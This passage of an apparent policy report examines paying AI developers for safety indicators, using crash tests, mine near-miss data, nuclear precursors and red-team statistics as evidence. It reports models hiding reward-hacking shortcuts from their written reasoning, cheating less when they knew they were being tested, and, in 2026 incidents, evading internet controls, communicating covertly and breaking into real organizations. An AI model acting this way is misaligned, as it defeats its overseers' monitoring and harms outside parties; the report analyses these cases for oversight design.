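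Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus in such a case, if the worker would do a reasonable amount of each task anyway. This is a serious argument for basing payments on safety spending, even though developers could relabel other spending as safety. The argument is weaker where a developer would do almost no unmeasured safety work without a bonus, because the bonus could then divert little effort from that work.

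### Two cases where only the measured part improved

Car makers provide an example of the teacher's problem. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, introduced a crash test in 2012 in which a quarter of the car's front strikes a barrier at 40 miles an hour. It always tested the driver's side, because many cars carry no passenger. Thirteen manufacturers changed the structure of 97 models in response, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned the top rating.

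In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs with the top rating, "good", and crashed them on the passenger's side. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), one would have earned "good" again, three "acceptable", two "marginal" and one "poor". In the worst, the Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and the passenger's door opened. That difference was larger than the test's normal variation, though some of the smaller differences were within it.

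The changes did protect drivers better, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them fix more models quickly. But a good rating did not show that the whole car was safe. An inspection would not have reliably exposed the problem either. With their bumper covers off, the Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides, yet both crumpled substantially more on the passenger's side. Mueller, who led the study, suggested in earlier research that manufacturers often use a stronger material or add a few millimeters of thickness, which nobody can see from outside. An auditor who checks that an AI developer has installed a safeguard could likewise miss how well it works.

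Two of the seven models also went through an older test, in which 40% of the front hits the barrier, and both did well on the passenger's side. IIHS says that countries where people drive on the left run that test on the other side, so a manufacturer selling worldwide has to strengthen both. A payer can create the same incentive by choosing at random what to test. IIHS does this in its roof-strength test, picking one side of the roof at random so that manufacturers reinforce both, according to Mays of the car-shopping site Cars.com. IIHS added a passenger-side test for the small-overlap crash in 2017. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating on it, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*.

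A case at Google was worse, because the problem grew while the measurement improved. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to pass a programming task's checks without solving the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

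According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions rose by 26% during the run. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. This was one small run and not part of any product, so the percentages may not apply to other models. Even so, a payer who had counted mentions of shortcuts would have paid for a 61% improvement while the behavior itself was apparently becoming more common.

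Before the penalty, written reasoning was a fairly good indicator, since the model discussed nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts. The pressure to improve the indicator spoiled it. A bonus can have the same effect as Google's mistake, though less directly than a training penalty. If Tarn earns money when its model's reasoning looks clean, it has a reason to train the model until the reasoning looks clean. A payer could avoid this by leaving the reasoning out of the payment and using it only to check other evidence.

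### Checking an indicator when there are no catastrophes

Doctors discovered that the heart drugs were dangerous by counting deaths. Prentice likewise suggests testing a surrogate with data on both the surrogate and the outcome it stands for. No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so there are no outcome data, and no statistical method can estimate how closely a red-team score tracks such an event.

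The best available substitute is a lesser harm that happens often enough to count, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files or cheats on a task. The headline of Cawley (2026) gives the usual reasoning: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. This hypothesis is reasonable, but experiments give it mixed support. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in much more serious ways, including sabotage. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an attempt to reproduce this with openly available models. The models learned to cheat consistently, but the more serious misbehavior appeared in only some tests. Under one training method, the models also learned to cheat while writing reasoning that described an honest attempt, so even the lesser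 harm was partly hidden.

There are reasons to expect the link between small harms and catastrophes to weaken as the stakes rise. Small harms are common partly because carelessness is enough to cause them, but a catastrophe might require a model to pursue a goal of its own or a skilled criminal to misuse it, and reducing carelessness might not affect either. Today's models may also be too weak to do serious damage whatever their tendencies, so a relationship measured on them may not hold for next year's. And some models behave differently when they know they are being watched. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it describes as tentative, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was a test of behavior. A model that was dangerous only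 when the stakes were high and nobody was testing it could have an excellent record on every lesser harm.

Still, a payer can rule out bad indicators this way, though it cannot prove that an indicator is good. The Treasury could ask an independent laboratory to make three copies of a model, leave the first alone, harden the second, and fit the third to the known test cases. The laboratory would score all three and count how often each caused a lesser harm on new tasks. If the second and third copies earned the same score but the third caused more harm, the score would have failed Prentice's condition before anyone paid for it. The laboratory would need to see about 350 harmful events from the untouched copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in harm, and simulated tasks can supply that many. It would have to repeat the exercise when developers moved to a new kind of model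 or found a new way to raise the score.

The Treasury would still have to judge whether what holds for lesser harms also holds for catastrophe, but it can adjust the payment to reflect that judgment. In the example above, the best payment was 0.2 per point, assuming that hardening certainly reduces the risk of catastrophe. If the Treasury believes there is only an even chance that it does, and that hardening is worthless if it doesn't, the expected value of hardening falls by half, and so does the best payment, to 0.1 per point.

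## Near-miss counts

A payer looking for a lesser harm to count might start with near misses, or catastrophes that almost happened. Airlines, chemical plants and mines have long tracked near misses, partly because these are much more common than disasters. If AI developers had 300 near misses for every catastrophe, a developer with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe would have about three near misses a year, and one with a 2% risk would have about six. After ten years, the Treasury would be comparing about 30 near misses with about 60, a gap too big to blame on luck, even though most likely neither developer would have had a catastrophe.

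The comparison is useful only if near misses and catastrophes share causes. Otherwise a developer could get rid of its near misses and remain as dangerous as before.

### The accident triangle

The figure of 300 comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for a US insurer and published his theory of industrial accidents in 1931. After studying about 50,000 incidents, he concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents with no injury. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many have taken this to mean that a company can reduce major injuries by reducing the incidents at the bottom.

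Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his data are no longer available. US mines are a good place to test the idea behind it, because they have to report certain dangerous events even when nobody gets hurt, including roof falls, explosions, failures of hoisting equipment and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used the records of 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine with more of these events in one year was more likely to have a fatal accident in the next.

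Mines that went on to have a fatal accident had reported 1.21 near misses per 200,000 hours of work (roughly a year's work for 100 people), compared with 0.18 at other mines. That is nearly seven times as many, while none of the injury rates differed between the two groups by much more than a factor of two.

Each additional event had a much smaller effect. The table gives the factor by which one more event multiplied the odds of a fatal accident the following year. The last column comes from *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up on 24,910 mines. The adjusted figures account for hours worked, since a big mine has more events of every kind. Those for 2000–2012 also account for the other three kinds of event.

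| Event in the previous year | 2000–2012, unadjusted | 2000–2012, adjusted | 2006–2017, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | 1.13 (may be chance) |
| Injury with days lost or restricted | 1.10 | 1.01 (may be chance) | 1.02 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (may be chance) | 1.04 |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Much of the unadjusted relationship between near misses and deaths reflects the size of the mine. In the 2000–2012 estimates, doubling the hours worked raises the odds of a fatal accident by about 70%, as much as 27 more near misses would. A payer who rewarded low raw counts would largely be rewarding small companies. Still, near misses were the only kind of event that predicted deaths after adjustment in both periods. The periods overlap by seven years, so they are not two independent tests.

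The evidence for the triangle itself was weaker. Under the mine regulator's own severity categories, injuries without lost working days predicted deaths slightly better than injuries with them, the opposite of what the triangle implies. Yorio and Moore found a triangle when they sorted mines by total days lost, but they had tried a number of groupings before choosing that one. They reject any fixed ratio between small and large accidents, and expect only that fewer small ones would mean fewer deaths, by an unknown amount.

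*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) lists the causes of each kind of event, and they overlap less than the triangle would suggest. Vehicles and other powered haulage caused 29% of deaths but only 0.4% of near misses. Roof falls made up 73% of near misses and 9% of deaths. This is probably because the official list of reportable events includes a roof fall that hurts nobody, but not a truck that narrowly avoids a miner. Handling materials was the leading cause of injuries, accounting for about a third of those with lost days, but was not among the top ten causes of death. A mine offered a bonus for fewer injuries could therefore earn it by buying lifting equipment, without making its trucks any safer.

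The count also depends on how willing people are to report. In the year after a fatal accident, a mine's near-miss reports rose by 67%, while its injuries showed no clear change. Yorio and colleagues think workers became more likely to report. If so, the count rose partly because people had started to take safety more seriously, and a payer would have penalized the mine for it.

Yorio and colleagues cite research that found the opposite relationship in some industries. In commercial aviation, more reported incidents went with fewer deaths, and in construction, pushing an already low injury count towards zero made fatal accidents more likely. One explanation is that pressure for low numbers discourages people from reporting risks. They also cite Bellamy's analysis of 23,000 serious accidents, which found that small accidents do reveal the causes of large ones, but only within the same type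 of hazard. None of this work shows that a company will prevent deaths by trying to reduce its near misses, and Yorio and colleagues say explicitly that they measured prediction, not causation.

### Bonuses for the wrong small events

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The year before, the refinery had reported the lowest injury rate in its history. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, the injury rate was the only safety measure in the site's bonus plan.

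Injury rates mostly measure slips, cuts and strains, which have little to do with whether a tower overflows. The board concluded, as quoted by Yorio and colleagues, that these rates "do not effectively predict a facility's risk for a catastrophic event". BP had more relevant events to count. The same vent system had released flammable material in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, and in six of them a vapor cloud formed near the ground but did not ignite. BP investigated only three of the eight.

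Five years later, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. In its annual statement to shareholders, Transocean described 2010 as the best year for safety in its history, by its own statistics. It gave its senior executives about two-thirds of the maximum safety bonus, which they later donated to a fund for the victims' families. One of the statistics was the rate of recordable injuries. The other scored each incident by how badly it could have hurt people, which was an improvement but evidently did not capture the danger of losing control of a well.

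Transocean had a near miss worth counting before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In December 2009, a crew on one of its North Sea rigs almost lost control of a well in very similar circumstances. The presidential commission on the disaster found that Transocean had drawn up lessons from the event, but that they never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen studied bonus schemes in hazardous industries for their book *Risky Rewards* (2015). They found that the safety part of a bonus typically depended on injuries to individual workers and gave managers little reason to think about explosions and other rare disasters. They advised keeping bonuses but tying them to indicators specific to the major hazard, such as leaks of flammable gas. The AI equivalent of an injury rate might be a count of rude or false answers from a chatbot. Such answers are common and easy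 to reduce, but they have little to do with whether a model could escape its developer's control.

### Weighting each event by how close it came

Nuclear regulators face the same problem as the Treasury, since reactor cores rarely melt. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a program to identify "precursors", meaning events that could have led to core damage. Its analysts start with a model of how an accident could unfold at the plant. They mark whatever broke during the event as broken in the model, then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. If three safeguards were left, and their chances of failing were independent at 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 50, the event had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in core damage.

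An event generally counts as a precursor if this figure, the conditional probability of core damage, is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. When a part has been faulty for months without causing an event, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over that time. In 2002, for example, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Nobody was hurt, but the commission put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, which is 6,000 times the minimum for a precursor.

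Weighting near misses by their chance of becoming a catastrophe can reverse a ranking. If Tarn has ten near misses in a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a rival, Heron, has one with a 1 in 100 chance, Heron has fewer near misses but a weighted total ten times higher.

| | Near misses | Chance that each becomes a catastrophe | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
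| Heron | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

By the raw count, Tarn looks ten times as dangerous as Heron. By the weighted sum, Heron is ten times as dangerous as Tarn.

The choice also affects what developers fix. If one company had all eleven events, eliminating the ten small ones would cut its count by 91% but its weighted sum by only 9%. Eliminating the large one would cut the count by 9% and the weighted sum by 91%. A bonus for a lower count would lead the company to work on the small events, particularly if those were cheaper to fix.

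If events of type i happen nᵢ times in a year and each has probability pᵢ of becoming a catastrophe, the weighted sum Σnᵢpᵢ estimates how many catastrophes to expect in such a year. In principle, this is the quantity the Treasury wants to pay on. But the estimate is right only if every catastrophe would have to begin with exactly one event on the list. The sum leaves out any route to catastrophe that nobody listed, and it double-counts an accident that passes through two listed events.

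It also needs the probabilities. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has a comparable model of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil's formula for charging developers damages after a near miss needs these probabilities too. In the example, Heron would stop looking worse than Tarn if its probability were really 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, and an honest expert could easily be wrong about an AI incident by that factor of ten.

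### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, four AI companies disclosed that models had got into the computer systems of real organizations during tests of how well the models could hack. The companies had switched off some of the usual safeguards for these tests, and the models were supposed to attack only practice targets.

The OpenAI case became public first. In July, several of its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations.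 In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

Meta disclosed one case in August, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own testing, in which testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model used it to take unauthorized actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

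Whether these incidents count as near misses depends on which outcome the payer is worried about. Google says that its incidents caused no damage, so they fit the ordinary definition of a near miss. In one of Anthropic's, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalog, lists the OpenAI case as harming both OpenAI and Hugging Face. A payer worried about any harm to outsiders should record that Anthropic incident and the OpenAI case as accidents. If the payer is worried about catastrophes, all of the incidents could be called near misses, but the payer would then have to judge how close each one came to catastrophe.

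The OpenAI case probably deserves the most weight. The models found unauthorized ways to communicate, worked together for days, and eventually gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI learned about the breach of Hugging Face only a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). At Anthropic, each incident involved a single copy of a model that was doing its assigned task and did not try to hide anything. These facts are reasons to rank the OpenAI case higher, but we can't use them to calculate a probability such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

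AI developers can rerun a near miss, which nuclear engineers cannot do. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack as soon as it realized the target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points partway through the incident, it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. In a simulated version of another incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Figures like these could help determine how much weight to give a near miss, but they estimate only the chance of the next step, not of the many further steps to a catastrophe. The newer models also took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

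The number of incidents is a poor guide to which developer is safest. The cases at Meta and Google and at least three of Anthropic's involved Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests. According to Xinhua, Irregular said that a made-up company in its tests shared a name with a real internet domain, and that some tests had internet access by mistake. A developer that did not use Irregular could have had a clean record with equally reckless models. The total also depends on whether incidents or test runs are counted. Anthropic's four incidents took place over seven test runs, four of which involved attacks on the same target, so its total could be four or seven.

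### What developers have to report

A payer would rather use a count that the law already requires than create a new one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can file reports confidentially.

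California's law sets a high bar for what counts as an incident. Stealing a model, tampering with it, or losing control of it qualifies only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also qualifies, but the law limits that term to risks of incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. These provisions cover accidents, and only one other provision covers something like a near miss. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

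Two news reports say that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI case. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not think the case met the threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, cites Politico as saying that the case fell outside the law's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The wording of the law supports both reports. Nobody died or was injured, and nobody has put the damage anywhere near $1 billion. A lawyer might invoke the law's deception provision because the models evaded OpenAI's controls, but they did so during a test, and it is unclear that they deceived anyone. Pho's headline is less accurate in calling the hacks the "first", because OpenAI's case was the first to become public, but Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January and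 Google's in May.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have been more useful to a payer because it covered certain events, such as a model acting without a user's request, if they gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Negotiators brought the bill closer to California's law before the governor signed it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with one in Illinois as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

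California recommends more incident reporting, independent testing while developers are still training a model, and the power to order an emergency shutdown in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 18, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law. The announcement mentions "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. This report has described about ten such cases above, so either the state knows of many more or it is counting differently.

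*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, and says that California still has to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. A payer needs even more information, because under present law a developer could go years without a reportable incident while its models broke into one company after another. An annual bonus for having no reportable incidents would go to nearly every developer.

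### How to lower the count without lowering the risk

A developer that helps define near misses can define them narrowly. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or testing, which would improve the law. But according to Constantin, OpenAI wants developers to monitor only for events that could get past an outside organization's security and expose its confidential information. A model's takeover of the developer's own systems would not count, although such a model may be closer to escaping human control than one that breaks into another organization's database.

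A developer can also keep the count low by not looking for incidents. OpenAI says an internal team noticed unauthorized internet access and messages between models in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what those signs meant. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's announcement, and its first search missed a set of records. The company came across the fourth incident while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. If every discovery had cost Anthropic part of a bonus, it would have had a reason not to search.

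A low count can mean bad monitoring. Say Tarn has 20 near misses in one year and its monitors catch half, so it reports ten. The next year it improves both its models and its monitors, has only 15 near misses, and catches 90% of them. It now reports 13 or 14, about a third more than the year before, even though the actual number of near misses fell by a quarter.

The Treasury could correct for this by measuring what share of near misses the monitors catch. It might hire an outside team to plant 50 fake near misses in Tarn's logs. If Tarn found 30 of them, its detection rate would be about 60%, and 12 real reports would suggest about 20 real events. With only 50 planted cases, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, so the estimate would range from 16 to 26. The fakes would also have to be as hard to spot as real near misses, which may be difficult to arrange when the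 real ones involve behavior nobody expected.

Developers can also reclassify events after finding them. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned in their behavior, because they had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A payer who counted only misalignment would have recorded none of these incidents in July and at least three in September, though the facts had not changed. Anthropic's revision went against its own interest, but a company with money at stake would be tempted to keep the first description. Google still says that its cases were not misalignment, and Meta blames its testing partner in its statement.

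If the payment depends on an incident rate, a developer can lower the rate by inflating the exposure. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 test runs make about 2 per 100,000. Its later search covered roughly 481 million records of many kinds and found the same four incidents, or less than 1 per 100 million. Anthropic searched so widely to avoid missing anything and did not present the result as a rate. But a developer could appear about 2,500 times as safe by calculating a rate that included records of activity in which a break-in was never likely. A payer should fix the denominator in advance and limit it to activity that carries the risk, for example by counting only the hours in which a model worked as an agent with access to hacking tools.

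Counting incidents without adjusting for exposure is no better, since raw counts grow with use. The AI Incident Database logged 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Another tracker, run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has averaged more than 300 incidents a month, so the counts in two reputable catalogs differ by about a factor of ten.

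The easiest way for a developer to keep its near-miss count low is to not report incidents. Google said nothing publicly about its May incidents for months, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), so a second-quarter bonus could have gone out before anyone objected. Victims may not report incidents either, because they may not notice them. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations in its July report, and neither had noticed anything. Outsiders also could not easily check a developer's count against what it told the state, since the California Legislature exempted incident reports from public-records requests.

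### Keeping payment for reports separate

The Treasury could pay for reports to discourage Tarn from staying silent about near misses, but this conflicts with paying for low counts. If the Treasury does both, Tarn will respond to whichever payment is larger.

Let c be the bonus Tarn loses when a near miss goes on its record, r the reward for reporting one, q the chance that somebody else discovers a hidden near miss, and F the extra fine for having hidden it. If a discovered near miss also goes on the record, reporting costs Tarn c − r and hiding costs it q(c + F) on average. Tarn therefore has a reason to report only if

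c − r < q(c + F).

Suppose a near miss costs Tarn $1 million in lost bonus, the chance that outsiders discover a hidden one is 5%, and the fine for hiding it is $9 million. If discovery costs Tarn both the fine and the bonus, hiding costs $500,000 on average, so the reward for reporting has to exceed $500,000. But if the reward exceeded $1 million, Tarn would profit from every near miss it reported, and might write up trivial events or become less careful about preventing real ones. The net penalty for a reported near miss must therefore be between zero and $500,000. A payer can't charge a developer more for an honest report than the developer expects to lose by hiding the event. When outsiders rarely discover hidden events, that expected loss is small, so the payer can tie only a small payment to the count.

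US aviation avoids the conflict between collecting reports and punishing violations by giving the two jobs to separate agencies. Since 1976, pilots have been able to send confidential reports of dangerous situations to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The number of reports is not used to score anyone's safety.

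An AI scheme could follow the same pattern. The Treasury could pay Tarn a fixed amount for running a good reporting system, judged by planted events and by how quickly and completely Tarn describes real ones. It could fine Tarn heavily for hiding an event, deduct nothing for a reported one, and base any reward for improved safety on a different indicator. The drawback is that a developer with many near misses would lose no money for them. The Treasury would still learn what went wrong, and could pay for repairs once an outside tester reruns the incident and confirms that the model no longer behaves the same way.

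## Red-team findings and forecasts of rare failures

The Treasury can count a near miss only after Tarn notices and reports it. Red-teaming depends less on Tarn's honesty, because the Treasury can hire the testers and inspect the results directly. The economic institute ZEW has proposed paying developers based on red-teaming. But a red team produces several numbers, and some depend more on the testers than on the model.

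### Counts, rates, effort and prices

Gray Swan, a security startup, runs public competitions in which anyone can try to get past the safeguards of AI models. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people took part in the November 2026 competition. They sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and got past the safeguards 157,308 times. All of these successes came from 1,179 people, about a quarter of the participants. Without them, the competition would have produced no findings, even though the models would have been just as easy to break.

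The success rate, which is findings divided by attempts, averaged 2.8% and ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If testers had sent 100,000 messages to Terra and 1,000 to Nemotron, they would have broken Terra about 300 times and Nemotron about 114 times, so a payer who counted findings would have penalized the safer model. But the rate still depends on who is testing. Beginners sending hopeless messages would lower it, and an expert repeating a trick that works would raise it.

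A low success rate can also sound more reassuring than it is. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get past the safeguards against helping with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of success on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A tester would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of success against Astra and about 12 against Neon. Astra is roughly four times as hard to break, but a determined attacker would be willing to make enough attempts against either model.

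Testers learn from their failures, so real attempts are not independent, and it is better to measure effort directly. Say the Treasury gives five teams up to 200 hours each with Tarn's model. Three succeed, after 40, 90 and 150 hours, and two run out of time. Together they spent 680 hours on three successes, or about 227 hours per success. If all five had failed after 1,000 hours in total, the rule of three would put the 95% lower bound on the average effort per success at about 333 hours.

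The Treasury could also let a market set the price of a finding. It would offer a reward for the first working break of Tarn's model and raise the reward until somebody claimed it. If nobody claimed it at $10,000 but somebody did at $50,000, finding a break probably costs skilled outsiders an amount between the two. A higher price the next year would suggest a safer model. Unlike a count of hours, the price reflects the testers' skill and computing costs as well as their time.

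But an unclaimed reward may only mean that the best testers were busy, or that someone else was paying more. That could be Tarn itself. If a public finding would cost it $5 million in lost bonus, it could offer the tester $1 million to keep quiet. The price of breaking an individual model is also hard to find. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes across 19 competitions, but the cost of breaking any one model can't be worked out from that total.

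### Why a count of findings measures effort

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much the number of findings depends on how many times testers repeat a request. They put 313 harmful requests, with no tricks added, to five openly available models trained to refuse such requests. They first took one answer to each request, then 10,000. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, as judged by another AI model.

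| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Depending on how much they tested, the testers could have reported 5 findings or about 232 for the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. The amount of testing even changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but the order reversed after about 1,000 answers per request. A payer therefore has to fix the amount of testing in advance, or Tarn could improve its score by negotiating a shorter test.

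Taking 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduced the number needed by sampling from a deliberately less safe copy of the model and correcting for the difference. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each such answer counts as only a thousandth of one. This let them estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would most likely have included no harmful ones. The tester needs access to the model's inner workings to make the copy, so the Treasury would have to require Tarn to provide that access. Innocent rewording of a request can also change the probability of a harmful answer by several factors of ten, so the test would have to cover many wordings.

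The shortcut fails if nobody can find an input that causes the failure. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses this problem. If a model misbehaves only in response to a cue that nobody can guess, sampling will give an estimate of zero. ARC's alternative is to estimate the chance of failure from the pattern of the model's internal activity, without finding an example. But this did worse than sampling in experiments on very small models, where the "failure" was producing a particular word or part of a word, so a payer can't rely on it yet.

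### Forecasting the worst query

A red team might send a thousand queries to a model that will answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to use the smaller set of queries to forecast rare behaviors in the larger one.

A query that usually produces a refusal may still produce a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. This chance is the query's elicitation probability, p. A tester can estimate p by asking the same question many times or, if the dangerous answer is a specific sentence, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Either method can tell the tester about the risk even when no attempt in the ordinary test has succeeded.

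Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

This is a straight line. The method is called the "Gumbel-tail method" because the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution has this shape. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Their forecast for the worst of n queries is the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

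In a made-up example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). When the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance that the worst query succeeds |
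|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The test stopped at 1,000 queries and probably produced no dangerous answer, but according to the forecast, somebody will find a query that works fairly often. And if 100,000 people each sent a query with only a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them got a dangerous answer.

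To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the actual worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* reports that 86% were within a factor of ten when forecasting from about 900 queries to 90,000.

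The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. Many of these errors would not have mattered in practice, because the probabilities were so small that even a huge relative error left them negligible. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to seek power or avoid being switched off. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

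These forecasts are too coarse to support a bonus for halving the risk, but a payer could use them to distinguish developers whose worst queries differ a hundredfold. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real queries are of the same kind, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Their longest extrapolation covered a factor of about 1,000, while going from a thousand queries to a billion covers a factor of a million.

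### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the forecast's errors come from. Chance makes the forecast too high on average. An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, points out that this is safer than a forecast that is too low. The forecast can also be wrong in either direction if the line bends beyond the range of the test. The most dangerous error occurs when the test happens to leave out a rare kind of query that appears in real use.

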